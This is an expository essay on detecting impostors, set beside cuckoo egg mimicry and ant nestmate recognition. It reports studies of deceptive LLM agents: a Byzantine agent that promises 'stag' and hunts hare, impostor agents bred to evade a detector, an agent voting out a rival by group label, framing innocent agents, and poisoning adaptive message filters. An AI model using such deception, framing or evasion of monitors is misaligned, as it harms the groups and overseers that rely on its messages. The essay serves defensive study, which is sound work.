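Accusations can break up a group by setting its members against one another, but a false promise can also do so by making cooperation too risky. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) tested this with a *Byzantine agent*, a group member that may behave arbitrarily. Four agents played a stag hunt, a game in which cooperating is worthwhile only if everyone does it. In each round, every agent broadcast one word and then chose to hunt stag or hare. Game theorists call such a message "cheap talk" because sending it doesn't lower the sender's score or commit the sender to anything. Hunting stag earned each agent 10 points if all four did it and nothing otherwise, while hunting hare always earned 3.

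Hunting stag is therefore the better bet only if there is more than a 30% chance that all three others will hunt stag too. If they decide independently and are equally reliable, each must be at least 67% likely to cooperate. A small loss of trust in everyone can be enough to end cooperation.

The main group consisted of Mixtral 8x22B, Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3. Other groups included GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each setting had 20 trials of five rounds. The researchers programmed the Byzantine agent to broadcast "stag" and hunt hare every time.

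Without a Byzantine agent, all four agents cooperated in 77% of rounds. With one, they never did, but this was guaranteed because that agent always chose hare. The other agents' reactions are more informative. They chose stag 98% of the time in the first round, but only 43% in the second and 38% in the fifth. With two Byzantine agents, the rate fell from 100% in the first round to 23% in the second.

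The agents' written reasoning shows that they noticed the deception after one round, but they could not restore cooperation because the game gave them no way to exclude or replace the liar. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good and earned 2.42 points a round, whereas Qwen and Llama mostly kept trying to cooperate and earned 0.45. These habits were largely stable in groups of two to six. The exception was GPT-4o, which gave up on cooperation in all 27 trials in groups of four but in only 10 of 27 in groups of five and six.

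The liar also did badly, earning 3 points a round, while agents in groups without a liar averaged 8. This deception therefore suits an adversary who benefits from the group's failure, whereas a drongo profits directly from its false alarm. A second version of the Byzantine agent hunted hare only half the time and earned 2.64 points, less than it would have earned by always hunting hare. The others earned 2.37, a difference well within the margin of error.

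El Mir and colleagues also varied the communication topology, meaning which agents could see one another's messages. In a ring, each agent saw its two neighbours' messages. In a star, one central agent saw every message, and the rest saw only the central agent's. None of these groups contained a Byzantine agent.

| Topology | All cooperated, agents told of the limits | All cooperated, agents not told |
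|---|---|---|
| Everyone sees everything | 70% | 100% |
| Ring | 5% | 100% |
| Star | 0% | 80% |

The researchers conclude that knowing about hidden messages destroys cooperation, while the missing information itself does little harm. But the instructions for agents who knew about the hidden messages also told them to consider what unseen players might have said, and included the question "Is it safe to cooperate?" That question may have caused much of the collapse. The other agents' instructions didn't give the number of players, and their game history omitted the actions of players they couldn't see.

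When the researchers put a liar at the centre of a star network whose members knew of the limits, the other agents chose stag only 13% of the time. They chose it 28% of the time when the liar was elsewhere, about the same as the 24% in a star with no liar. The liar thus seems to have reduced cooperation only when it was at the centre.

### Why easy expulsion rewards false accusations

A group in a stag hunt would benefit from being able to expel a liar, but every power to expel is also open to abuse. Suppose that a false accusation gets its target expelled with probability *e*, that this is worth *V* to the attacker and that a failed accusation costs the attacker *K*. The accusation pays on average if

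*eV* > (1 − *e*)*K*.

If a failed accusation carries no penalty, any chance of success makes a false one worthwhile. Lowering the standard of proof raises *e*, which makes success more likely and the penalty less likely. In a group that expels a member on a single accusation, one attacker could remove all the others one by one. Requiring a second accuser would stop a lone attacker but would also protect an impostor whose misconduct only one agent had seen.

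Requiring many votes to remove an agent does not ensure that agents vote on conduct. *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a game in which 12 agents voted on whom to remove. One agent tried to gather the eight votes it needed against another only because removing the target would shrink the GPT group. The accuser was itself a GPT model, but the researchers had told it that it was a Gemma. This example shows that an agent can use a group label in place of evidence. It doesn't show that agents look for scapegoats unprompted, because the game required the players to reduce their numbers.

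Le Mercier and colleagues propose taking the decision away from the agents. In their most successful setting, the separate detector silently expelled any agent to which it assigned a probability above 50% of being an impostor. It removed the impostor in 89% of games, after an average of seven team decisions, and expelled only one honest agent across all 20 games. The team's median score rose from −284.5 to +262, about the same as that of a team with no impostor.

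Silent expulsion avoids open accusations, but an impostor might still frame honest agents. The detector's input for judging an honest agent included the impostor's analysis, so an impostor might learn to write analyses that cast suspicion on others. The researchers bred their impostors to do damage and escape detection, not to get honest agents expelled. They also did not test silent expulsion in a group with no impostor, where every expulsion would be a false rejection.

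### Evidence, independent accusers and a cost for accusing

Requiring evidence works only if the accuser can't forge it. Du and Chen tested this by adding false entries to records of robot accidents. With an unsigned record, the forgeries framed an innocent agent in all 450 tests. When every message carried a digital signature and the record was sealed against later changes, the forgeries failed verification and left the verdict unchanged.

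An insider can still frame an agent without forging anything. Suppose a malicious agent issues a harmful command only when it has received a certain routine message from its victim, and cites that message as the reason. The victim's message is then a cause of the harm, because the harm would not have happened without it. In 600 simulated incidents, such attacks always made an innocent agent a cause.

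Du and Chen's system therefore requires both causation and a breach of duty before it finds an agent culpable. The duties are rules registered in advance, such as a requirement that an agent combining several answers follow a stated method. The system checks the accused agent's signed messages and the inputs it acted on against these rules. It found none of the 600 victims culpable and identified the attacker each time.

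This protection depends on keeping the signing keys secret and recording all communication between agents. It also depends heavily on how the operators define the duties. When the researchers changed only the duties in simulated incidents and kept the facts the same, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases. An adversary who can influence the duties may not need to forge evidence.

Honest mistakes are less likely to lead to an expulsion when the accusers are independent. If each of three agents wrongly suspects an innocent teammate 10% of the time, and their errors are unrelated, all three will suspect that teammate only 0.1% of the time. But three copies of the model that almost always blames the first link would nearly always agree. Yang and colleagues make the general point that shared models, prompts or sources can make agreement look like stronger evidence than it is. *POIROT*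 (2026) has agents audit failures in their own group, and tests this on a clinical system and a trading system with faults that the researchers inserted. Finding those faults is easier than finding faults when some of the auditors lie.

Making accusers share the blame can discourage false accusations. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that rejects a message, claiming that the signature is invalid. An auditor who did not see the exchange cannot tell whether the sender sent a bad message or the receiver is lying, so the proposed rule gives both a mark. An agent that falsely accuses five neighbours once each collects five marks, while each neighbour gets one, so the liar's reputation should suffer most over time.

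The rule works less well against a coordinated attack. If five malicious agents each accuse the same honest agent once, the honest agent collects five marks and each attacker only one. Shared blame may also discourage honest agents from reporting a real fault. Penalizing failed accusations more heavily may discourage them too, unless the evidence makes true accusations much more likely to succeed than false ones.

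Removing an agent, unlike killing a queen, need not be permanent, so a group could suspend a suspect on fairly weak evidence and require much stronger evidence to expel it. Suspensions would have to be short or hard to repeat, because an attacker who could keep renewing a genuine member's suspension would not need to get it expelled.

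## How hosts tell their own from forgeries

A group can suspend or expel an impostor only if it can tell the impostor from a genuine member. Birds have the same problem with eggs. A brood parasite's chick often kills the host's own young, so a host gains by throwing out foreign eggs, but it loses part of its brood whenever it throws out one of its own by mistake. Biologists can measure how often hosts keep a foreign egg or throw out their own by swapping eggs in wild nests and watching what the parents do.

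### Where to set the threshold

In 1989 the biologist H. Kern Reeve modelled how ants and other animals trade off false rejection against false acceptance. In his model, an animal rejects whatever differs from its template by more than a threshold. According to *The evolution of conspecific acceptance threshold models* (Scharf, Suarez and colleagues, 2020), a review that Reeve co-wrote, the best compromise depends on how often the animal meets impostors and how much each kind of error harms it.

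The calculation is simple if the differences follow a bell curve. Suppose that a host's own eggs average 0 on some scale of difference from the template and foreign eggs average *δ*, both with a standard deviation of 1. A fraction *p* of the eggs are foreign. The host loses *C*_R for each of its own eggs that it rejects and *C*_A for each foreign egg that it accepts. If it rejects everything above a threshold *t*, its average loss per egg is

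(1 − *p*)*C*_R[1 − Φ(*t*)] + *pC*_AΦ(*t* − *δ*),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *x*. The loss is smallest where a tiny change in *t* adds as much of one loss as it removes of the other:

(1 − *p*)*C*_R*φ*(*t*) = *pC*_A*φ*(*t* − *δ*),

where *φ* is the height of the curve. Taking logarithms and solving for *t* gives

*t** = *δ*/2 + (1/*δ*) · ln[(1 − *p*)*C*_R / (*pC*_A)].

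The first term is the midpoint between the two averages. The second makes the host more lenient when foreign eggs are rare or false rejections do a lot of harm. The table gives results for *p* = 5%.

| Separation *δ* | *C*_A / *C*_R | Best threshold *t** | Own eggs rejected | Foreign eggs accepted | Loss, compared with accepting everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2.47 | 0.7% | 68% | 81% |
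| 2 | 10 | 1.32 | 9% | 25% | 43% |
| 1 | 10 | 1.14 | 13% | 56% | 80% |
| 0.5 | 10 | 1.53 | 6% | 85% | 97% |

When accepting a foreign egg does as much harm as rejecting one of the host's own, the best policy still accepts about two thirds of the foreign eggs. The host's own eggs outnumber foreign ones 19 to 1, so even a slightly stricter rule would do more harm than it prevented. A bird that raises cuckoos may therefore be following the best policy available to it, rather than lacking an evolved defence. If accepting a foreign egg does ten times as much harm as rejecting one of its own, the host should be much stricter, even though it would lose 9% of its own eggs.

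No threshold is much use against a very good forgery. As *δ* approaches 0, the two curves merge, and any threshold rejects nearly the same share of the host's own eggs as of foreign ones. The best threshold then moves towards infinity, which means accepting every egg, or towards minus infinity, which means rejecting every egg, if foreign eggs are common or harmful enough. At *δ* = 0.5, the best threshold reduces the host's losses by only 3% compared with accepting every egg.

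### Whether animals adjust their thresholds

Animals seem to adjust their thresholds roughly as the theory predicts. Scharf and colleagues found 361 papers that cited Reeve's, 45 of which used his models to make a prediction. The results agreed with the prediction in about 80% of those 45, agreed partly in 11% and disagreed in 9%. Scharf and colleagues counted papers without pooling their measurements of the effect, and researchers may be less likely to publish a failed prediction.

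Some examples correspond closely to terms in the formula. Honeybees let in more bees from other hives when nectar is plentiful and robbery does less harm. Ruiz-Raya and Soler (2020), in *Signal detection and optimal acceptance thresholds in avian brood parasite–host systems*, describe an experiment in which great reed warblers usually accepted foreign eggs that closely resembled their own. They ejected such eggs more often if they had already found an obviously foreign egg in the nest, presumably because that egg was evidence that *p* was high. Reed warblers at Wicken Fen in England have become much less likely to eject eggs since the 1980s, as cuckoos have grown scarcer. The University of Cambridge notes that most of these warblers have only one or two summers to breed, so a mistaken rejection is a serious loss.

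Parasites can also alter the losses. Great spotted cuckoos destroy the clutches of magpies that have removed a cuckoo egg, and the magpies then accept more cuckoo eggs in later nesting attempts. Losing the clutch makes rejection less worthwhile, which has the same effect on the best threshold as a lower *C*_A.

The hosts of the nearly scentless wasp *Polistes atrimandibularis*, described earlier, are an exception. They made more errors of both kinds than wasps in unparasitised nests, even though they meet more outsiders and so should be stricter. A change of threshold alone cannot explain this, because it reduces one kind of error while increasing the other. Scharf and colleagues suggest that the parasite may be interfering with its hosts' ability to discriminate, a possibility that Reeve's models leave out.

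### Differences that the receiver ignores

The separation *δ* must be a difference that the receiver perceives and uses. All eggs of the tawny-flanked prinia, an African warbler, carry fine scribbled lines, while those of its parasite, the cuckoo finch, have none. In *Combined measures of mimetic fidelity explain imperfect mimicry*, Dixit, Choi and colleagues (2023) measured the scribbles by the ratio of squared perimeter to area, which is large for long, thin markings. A statistical classifier that used this and other traits correctly identified 91% of prinia eggs and 86% of cuckoo finch eggs.

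The researchers then improved the forgery by painting scribbles on cuckoo finch eggs and placing them in prinia nests. The prinias rejected 65% of these eggs, compared with 57% of eggs with painted blotches and 62% of eggs brushed with plain water. Each group had only 13 to 17 eggs, so the test could have missed a modest effect, but the prinias apparently did not use scribbles to identify foreign eggs, even though scribbles are the most telling difference between the two species' eggs. They may be unable to see such thin lines.

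Hosts may also notice a colour difference in only one direction. Ruiz-Raya and Soler report that some thrushes reject eggs that are browner than usual instead of responding to the size of the difference. Such a host could accept a parasite's egg that is much too blue.

Among army ants, odour does not fully explain which guests get attacked. In *Multiple phenotypic traits as triggers of host attacks towards ant symbionts*, Von Beeren, Brückner and colleagues (2021) watched *Eciton* ants meet 314 guests of 29 species and found no clear relationship between aggression and how closely a guest's odour matched the colony's. In one rove beetle species, the adults' odour was 90% similar to that of the workers, yet 19% of their contacts with ants were aggressive. The larvae's odour was only 29% similar, and 1% of their contacts were aggressive. The ants also rarely attacked the smallest guests.

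These results are compatible with the silverfish experiment described earlier, in which separation from the colony led to a weaker match and more attacks. All the *Eciton* guests were already living with the ants when the researchers collected them, so the sample probably lacked animals whose odour would have got them killed. Their absence would weaken any relationship between odour and aggression.

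### Signatures that one forgery cannot match

An *identity signature* is a trait that is consistent within one individual and different between individuals. Suppose that a host species lays several types of egg, that each female lays only one type, and that type *i* belongs to a share *p*ᵢ of the females. If the forgeries come in the same mix and parasites choose nests at random, a host and a forgery are both of type *i* with probability *p*ᵢ². The overall chance of a match is

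Σ*p*ᵢ²,

which is 1/6 for six equally common types. If one type makes up half the population and five others 10% each, the chance rises to 30%, and a parasite that laid only the common type would match half the nests. When all the types are equally common, a parasite cannot improve its chances by specialising in one of them.

The fork-tailed drongo, which steals food with false alarms, is itself deceived by African cuckoos that lay forged eggs in its nests. *When perfection isn't enough* (Lund, Dixit and colleagues, 2023) compared the two species' eggs in Zambia. Their average colours were too similar for a drongo to tell apart. Of four pattern measures, only one differed reliably, and it reflected how much of the egg the markings covered and how they were spread. A classifier correctly identified 65% of cuckoo eggs and 67% of drongo eggs, compared with 50% expected by guessing.

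Different drongos, however, lay very different eggs, ranging from white to reddish-brown and from plain to heavily blotched. The researchers replaced one egg in each of 114 nests with another drongo's egg, choosing a close match where they could. The drongos rejected 76 of these eggs. The overall difference in pattern predicted their decisions better than any single trait did, which suggests that they respond to whatever differs in a particular case.

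Lund and colleagues used this relationship to simulate cuckoos laying at random, pairing real cuckoo eggs with drongo eggs 1,000 times. The model predicted that drongos would reject 93.7% of the cuckoo eggs. The predicted rate fell to 35.9% in simulated populations without signatures, where every cuckoo laid the average cuckoo egg and every drongo the average drongo egg. In terms of the threshold model, *δ* is close to 0 between the two species, but each drongo compares an egg with her own, and most forgeries differ greatly from her particular pattern.

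The 93.7% is a prediction based on only 28 independent cuckoo eggs, not a count of ejected ones. The difference in pattern explained only about 30% of the variation in the drongos' decisions. The contrast between the two simulations is more reliable than either figure. If the prediction is roughly right, a cuckoo that lays 20 eggs a year gets one or two accepted and, after losses to predators and other accidents, produces about one surviving chick every four years. In six of the experiments, the drongos mistakenly threw out one of their own eggs, and in four of those six they kept the foreign egg.

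### Fewer errors of both kinds

In the threshold model, a host can reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other, unless its own eggs become easier to tell from forgeries. Dixit, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Categorical identity signatures can reduce host error rates during brood parasitism*, found that the zitting cisticola, another host of the cuckoo finch, makes fewer errors of both kinds than other hosts. Its eggs have a blue or white background, speckles or large blotches, and pale or dark markings. Dark blotches do not occur, so there are six distinct types, with few eggs in between. Prinia eggs vary just as visibly, but their colours and patterns grade into one another.

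The researchers swapped an egg in each of 90 cisticola nests for an egg from another cisticola. The birds rejected 51 of the 52 eggs that were of a different type from their own and accepted 35 of the 38 that were of the same type. Overall, they accepted 40% of the foreign eggs, compared with about half in the other three host species tested. The 40% is probably higher than it would be in nature, because the eggs available to the researchers matched the host's type 42% of the time, not the 17% expected by chance.

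To correct for this, the researchers combined measurements of real cuckoo finch eggs with a statistical model of each host's decisions. They estimated that zitting cisticolas would accept 15.2% of parasitic eggs and prinias 34.7%. The cisticola figure is close to the one in six that the match formula gives for equally common types.

The cisticolas also rejected fewer of their own eggs. They rejected their own egg in one of the 90 trials, but the model estimated a rate of 11.0%, so the model may overstate this error. Its estimate was still the lowest for the four species, though only slightly below that for the croaking cisticola, which also has one egg trait that falls into distinct types.

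Distinct types help because each female lays eggs of only one type, so she can overlook small differences within that type and still reject every egg of another. With *n* equally common types, a host that strictly follows this rule never rejects its own eggs and accepts one parasitic egg in *n*. With two types, half of the parasitic eggs would match, so the host would not do better than the prinias, but with three or more types it would.

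The study covers only four host species, so something else about zitting cisticolas could explain their success. It is also unclear why other hosts haven't evolved distinct types. Dixit and colleagues suggest that a female with an intermediate egg may do well when the parasites copy only the common types. If so, intermediate eggs may gradually blur the distinct types, even though those types benefit the population as a whole.

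### Consistent eggs or distinctive eggs

A signature should work best if a female's eggs closely resemble one another (consistency) and differ from those of other females (distinctiveness). In the threshold model, consistency narrows the curve for the host's own eggs, and distinctiveness moves the curve for foreign eggs further from it. Biologists therefore expected hosts to evolve both.

Caves, Dixit and colleagues (2021) examined 1,942 eggs from 25 species of African warblers and weavers in *Hosts elevate either within-clutch consistency or between-clutch distinctiveness of egg phenotypes*. Eggs within a clutch were no more alike in parasitised species than in the others, and species whose eggs differed more between clutches tended to have less uniform clutches. The researchers propose that each defence makes the other less necessary. A host with very distinctive eggs seldom meets a close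 forgery, so it gains little from more uniform clutches.

This explanation fits only part of the evidence. When the researchers measured distinctiveness by how much each trait varied, the trade-off also appeared in unparasitised species. The way a bird deposits pigment may make it hard for its eggs to be both repeatable and unpredictable. When they measured distinctiveness by how unpredictably the traits combined, the trade-off appeared only in parasitised species, but the difference between the two groups lost statistical significance in some of the checks.

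How traits combine determines how many types of egg a forger has to match. Suppose eggs are equally often blue or white and equally often speckled or blotched. If colour and marking vary independently, there are four types, and a forgery of one type matches a quarter of the time. If all the blue eggs are speckled and all the white ones blotched, there are only two types, and the forgery matches half the time, although each trait varies as much as before.

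For continuous traits, researchers can separate the two sources of variety with entropy, a measure of unpredictability. If the traits follow bell curves, the part of the entropy that differs between species is half of

Σ ln(*σ*ᵢ²) + ln det(*R*),

where *σ*ᵢ is the standard deviation of trait *i* and det(*R*) is the determinant of the matrix of correlations between traits. For two traits with correlation *r*, det(*R*) is 1 − *r*². It is 1 when the traits are independent and falls to 0 when one trait predicts the other exactly.

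Caves, Stevens and colleagues (2015), in *Hosts of avian brood parasites have evolved egg signatures*, calculated this for nine traits in 22 of these warbler and weaver species. Parasitised species had higher entropy, mainly because their traits were less correlated. The difference in correlation held in every version of the analysis, but the difference in how much individual traits varied was significant in only one. Hosts thus seem to have gained more by combining existing features in new ways than by evolving more extreme ones.

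### Templates that learn the wrong thing

Checking eggs against a remembered template fails if the template is wrong. Many birds learn what their eggs look like during their first breeding attempt. According to Ruiz-Raya and Soler, a bird that finds a parasite's egg in that first nest may learn it as one of its own and accept similar eggs in later years. Some hosts seem to update their template at each breeding attempt, which gives them a chance to correct the error but also exposes them to new ones.

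Ants can also learn to accept foreign eggs. *Innate and learned components of egg recognition in the ant Camponotus floridanus* reports that workers from young colonies let only 12% of the eggs of another species' queen survive, compared with 97% of their own queen's. Workers accepted foreign eggs after several weeks of exposure to them. They accepted eggs carrying the pheromone of a highly fertile queen of their own species without such exposure, so that response seems to be innate. An innate response protects ants from learning the wrong signal, but it also gives a parasite a fixed signal to copy.

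*Distributed nestmate recognition in ants* describes a model in which each ant's boundary between familiar and foreign odours shifts to include the odours it meets. The model can explain why untreated ants attack nestmates carrying an added compound more than the treated ants attack them. Researchers had kept the treated ants together, and these ants had apparently learned to accept the new compound while still recognising the old odour.

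It can be hard to tell from behaviour whether an animal has a template. In *How Do Oriental Reed Warblers Recognize Cuckoo Eggs?* (2025), warblers accepted every egg from another member of their species, even before they had laid any themselves, but rejected most eggs that looked clearly different. They may have compared the eggs with a remembered or inborn template, or they may have been unsure about the close matches and accepted them because wrongly rejecting an egg would be worse than wrongly accepting one.

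### Judging agents' messages by style or behaviour

A filter for agents' messages can work like a host's template, by modelling how an agent normally writes or behaves and flagging messages that differ too much from that. Groups of agents are poorly suited to this defence, because agents that run on the same model with similar instructions write in much the same way. In the match formula they form a single type, so a forger with access to the same model matches all of them. A single agent may also write a plan, a block of code and an error report within a minute, so the filter has to accept a wide range of messages from it.

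Developers could give each agent its own style, but this would help only against an attacker who cannot read the agents' messages. A cuckoo finch lays in its hosts' nests more or less at random and cannot change its egg to suit the nest, but an attacker who has seen one agent's messages can target that agent and have a model copy its style. Egg patterns and writing styles are both open to view, unlike the vocal passwords some birds use.

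*Illusion* (Cheung, Guo and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to testing such filters, though it had a different purpose. It aimed to stop a spy who has obtained a group's messages from working out which agents send messages to which others. The system adds fake links, usually up to three, along which agents send extra messages. A genuine agent writes each fake message, drawing on its own work and on what the receiver has already been told, and is instructed to make it indistinguishable from a real one. The researchers then checked whether a spy could pick out the fakes by their content.

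They scored the filters by *F*₁, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged messages that are fake) with recall *R* (the share of fakes that the filter flags):

*F*₁ = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

One filter discarded the messages least similar to the group's task. It scored 0.53, even though the researchers gave it the exact number of fakes. It discarded that many messages, so for each fake it missed, it discarded a genuine message instead. Its precision and recall were therefore equal. It caught about half the fakes, and nearly half of the messages it discarded were genuine. A language model acting as judge scored 0.39, barely better than chance.

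The filters even made the spy's task harder, because their false rejections removed evidence that the spy needed. The better of two methods for working out the real links scored 0.63 on all the messages, but 0.50 after the judge filtered them and 0.49 after the similarity filter did.

These figures do not measure how well agents can detect an impostor. Genuine members wrote the fakes, and the researchers selected those that had little effect on their receivers. An impostor usually wants to change what the receiver does, and an unusual request may be easier to notice than an unusual style. The filters also had no record of how each agent normally wrote. Still, the study suggests that content alone provides little evidence of forgery when the forger has the same model and information as the genuine sender.

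A filter that keeps learning from the messages it accepts may, like a bird or an ant, learn from a forger. Suppose that genuine messages average 0 on the filter's scale, that the filter tracks the average *m* of recently accepted messages, and that it rejects anything more than *t* above *m*. An attacker supplies a share *s* of the accepted messages and places each one just inside the limit. The average stops moving when the attacker's pull in one direction equals the genuine messages' pull in the other:

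*m* = *st*/(1 − *s*).

With *t* = 2.47, an attacker who supplies 5% of the messages shifts the average by 0.13, one who supplies half shifts it by 2.47, and one who supplies 80% shifts it by almost 10. A filter trained on plenty of honest messages is therefore fairly safe, but one that learns from a few messages by a newly connected agent may treat the attacker's behaviour as normal.

### When forgeries are rare

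Even a filter that separates forgeries fairly well will produce mostly false alarms if attacks are rare. If it flags a share *h* of forged messages and a share *f* of genuine ones, the share of its alarms that are correct is

*ph* / [*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*].

If a group exchanges 100,000 messages and 100 of them are forged, the stricter filter worked out earlier (*δ* = 2, threshold 1.32) flags 75 of the forgeries and about 9,300 genuine messages, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are correct. Real filters have the same problem. If one agent card in a thousand were bad, GPT-5.5 would raise about 56 false alarms for every correct one, given its error rates in the card tests described earlier.

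Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but also lets most forgeries through. If one message in a thousand is forged and a false acceptance is still ten times as harmful as a false rejection, the best threshold is 3.30. At that threshold, the filter flags about 50 genuine messages and catches only 10 of the 100 forgeries.

Requiring two filters to agree partly solves the problem. If their errors are independent, two filters with the threshold at 1.32 would both flag 56 forgeries and about 870 genuine messages, so 6% of the alarms would be correct. As with accusers, the improvement would probably be smaller if both filters were built on the same model.

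Making false alarms less harmful would help more. For example, an agent could hold a suspicious message while it asks the supposed sender, through a separate channel, whether the message is genuine. Suppose that one message in a thousand is forged, and that accepting a forgery is a thousand times as harmful as making one such enquiry. The logarithm in the threshold formula is then almost 0, and the best threshold falls to 1. The group would query about 16% of its genuine messages and catch 84% of the forgeries, provided the attacker could not also forge the reply.

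## Passwords, cryptographic signatures and what they prove

A reply is hard to forge if it depends on something only the genuine sender knows. The superb fairy-wren (*Malurus cyaneus*), a small Australian songbird, seems to teach its chicks such a secret before they hatch. Software agents can use a stronger method, the digital signature, which anyone can check without learning how to forge it. But two attacks on agents using the A2A protocol show that deception is still possible when a signature is valid.

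### A call learned in the egg

A female fairy-wren starts calling to her eggs around the tenth day of incubation. Her call includes a note that differs from one female to another, and her chicks later beg with a very similar note. Colombelli-Négrel, Griggio, Kleindorfer and colleagues (2012), in *Embryonic Learning of Vocal Passwords in Superb Fairy-Wrens Reveals Intruder Cuckoo Nestlings*, describe this note as a password that parents use to detect cuckoo chicks.

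To find out whether chicks learn the note or inherit it, the researchers swapped eggs among 22 nests, according to Scientific American's *Wrens Teach Eggs to Sing*. The chicks' begging calls resembled those of the foster mother who had incubated them more than those of their genetic mother. In playback tests, adults responded more to the begging calls of chicks from their own nest than to those of other wrens or cuckoos. The father also knows the note, because the female uses it when she begs him for food.

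A cuckoo embryo in the same nest also hears the call. *A Mother's Secret Password* reports that wren embryos are exposed to it for about five days and cuckoo embryos for about two, apparently too little time to learn it. Wren chicks also matched their mother's call better if she had called more often.

Heart-rate measurements confirm that the embryos can hear. *Nestling Begging Calls Resemble Maternal Vocal Signatures* (Kleindorfer, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports the results of playing notes to 27 fairy-wren eggs. The embryos' heart rates, which drop when they attend to a sound, fell further for the password note than for another note from the same calls. But an embryo that hears a call doesn't necessarily learn to copy it. *Prenatal auditory learning in avian vocal learners and non-learners* (Colombelli-Négrel, Hauber and colleagues, 2021) found that quail and penguin embryos also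 responded to calls, and responded less as the calls continued, although biologists do not usually class either bird as a vocal learner. The egg swaps are therefore the main evidence that fairy-wrens copy the note.

### How cuckoo chicks get by

Fairy-wrens still feed many cuckoo chicks. In earlier research by Naomi Langmore, cited in *Fairy Wrens Teach Secret Passwords to Unborn Chicks* (Yong, 2012), they abandoned only 40% of the nests that held a lone Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick.

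Chicks of this cuckoo can adjust their calls. *Re-evaluating vocal production learning in non-oscine birds* (ten Cate, 2021) describes an experiment in which researchers moved newly hatched cuckoos from fairy-wren nests to nests of another host, the buff-rumped thornbill. The cuckoos at first called like fairy-wren chicks, then varied their calls and settled on ones much like a thornbill chick's, although they had no thornbill chicks in the nest to copy. The foster parents most likely trained the cuckoos to deceive them by bringing more food after calls that sounded right.

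Such partial rewards make a password much easier to guess. A password of eight random letters has 26⁸, or about 209 billion, possible values. If the checker rewards each correct letter, a guesser can work on one letter at a time and needs at most 8 × 26 = 208 attempts. The thornbill experiment, however, shows only that a cuckoo can find the typical call of a host species. Finding the particular note of one nest may be harder. Scientific American quotes Kleindorfer as saying there is evidence that cuckoo chicks try different calls to guess it.

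Parents also seem to use evidence other than the password. A bronze-cuckoo chick throws out the other eggs or chicks, so it is always alone, and fairy-wrens sometimes abandon a lone chick of their own. Before the password study, Langmore, Cockburn and colleagues found in *Flexible cuckoo chick-rejection rules in the superb fairy-wren* that experienced females made better decisions about lone chicks than inexperienced ones. Females were also more likely to abandon a lone chick when adult cuckoos were around, as the threshold theory in the previous section predicts.

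These findings are compatible with a password, but they make it hard to tell how many rejections it causes. Cuckoos were very scarce where the password researchers worked, so they relied mainly on playbacks, and a parent that responds less to a recording might not abandon a live chick. Nobody seems to have published a direct rebuttal, but some later work is cautious. *Parent-embryo acoustic communication* states only that the resemblance "is thought to allow" parents to discriminate against cuckoos. Kleindorfer and colleagues found that chicks across eight related species matched their mother better if she called slowly, and they acknowledge that inheritance could explain this.

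### Why shared secrets leak

Anyone who hears a password can repeat it. A mother wren has to call hers aloud to teach it, and it works because the cuckoo has too little time to learn it. A cuckoo that learned faster, or spent longer in the egg after the calling began, would learn it too. Kleindorfer and colleagues report from their earlier work that females call more when cuckoos are a greater threat, but that frequent calling makes predators more likely to find the nest.

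Agents' passwords and access keys leak in a similar way. An agent that logs in with a password sends the whole secret to the service, so a fake service can collect it and use it elsewhere. Careful services store a scrambled version, so a thief who steals the database cannot easily recover the password, but this does not help if the agent sends the password to a fake service.

A shared secret also lets anyone who can check it impersonate the others who hold it. If 1,000 agents recognise one another by a single password, any of them can pose as any other. Giving each pair its own secret would prevent this but require 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 secrets.

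### How a digital signature works

A digital signature uses two numbers, a secret key for signing and a public key for checking. In Schnorr's scheme, one of the simplest, everyone knows a large prime number *p* and a number *g* whose powers, divided by *p*, leave remainders that repeat every *q* steps. The signer chooses a secret key *x* and publishes

*y* = *g*ˣ mod *p*,

where "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*. To sign a message *m*, the signer does the following:

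1. Choose a new secret number *k* and calculate *R* = *g*ᵏ mod *p*.
2. Put *R* and *m* through a hash function, a public procedure that turns any text into a number *e* and gives an unpredictably different number if the text changes at all.
3. Calculate *s* = (*k* + *ex*) mod *q*, and send *R* and *s* along with the message.

The receiver works out *e* from *R* and the message, then checks whether

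*g*ˢ = *R* · *y*ᵉ (mod *p*).

The two sides agree for a genuine signature because *g* to the power *k* + *ex* is *g*ᵏ multiplied by (*g*ˣ)ᵉ.

With very small numbers, let *p* = 23, *g* = 2 and *q* = 11. A signer with the secret key 7 publishes 2⁷ mod 23 = 13. If *k* is 5, then *R* = 9. If the hash gives *e* = 3, then *s* = (5 + 21) mod 11 = 4. The receiver calculates 2⁴ mod 23 = 16 and 9 × 13³ mod 23 = 16, and accepts because the two values match. If an attacker changes the message so that *e* becomes 4, the second value becomes 1 and the check fails.

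The receiver never needed the number 7. With numbers this small, an attacker could find it by trying every possibility, but Ed25519, a widely used relative of this scheme, has around 7 × 10⁷⁵ possible keys. Nobody has published a practical way to work out the secret key from the public one on an ordinary computer. The receiver also answers only yes or no, so a forger learns nothing from a nearly correct attempt, whereas a cuckoo chick with a nearly correct signal gets a little more food.

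The public key that checks a digital signature cannot be used to forge one, and no known animal signal has this property. A wren that can recognise the password knows what to sing, and an ant's template describes the odour that a parasite needs. Some animal signals are hard to fake for physical reasons, such as a croak too deep for a small toad to produce. But a deep croak is evidence of the toad's size and cannot authenticate a separate message. A digital signature applies to one exact text, so an attacker cannot transfer it to another text the way a silverfish can carry an ant's scent on its own body. A thousand agents need only a thousand pairs of keys, and none of them can use another's public key to impersonate it.

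Signatures are quick to check. *Cartograph* (2026), a proposed directory of tools for agents, signs a description of each tool server with Ed25519. Signing 22 descriptions took under 50 milliseconds, and checking one took under a millisecond. The language models that Guirao Aguilera and colleagues used to look for deception in agent cards took between 1 and 17 seconds per card. The two methods detect different problems, but checking a signature takes so little time that it is worthwhile even when forgeries are very rare.

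### Proving identity with a fresh number

A recorded signature is still genuine when someone plays it back. An attacker who copies a signed request to pay €100 could send it again the next day. A *challenge-response* exchange prevents this by making the signer answer a question that has never come up before:

1. The checker sends a long random number.
2. The agent signs a short text containing that number, its own name and the checker's name.
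3. The checker verifies the signature with the agent's public key and confirms that the number and both names are right.

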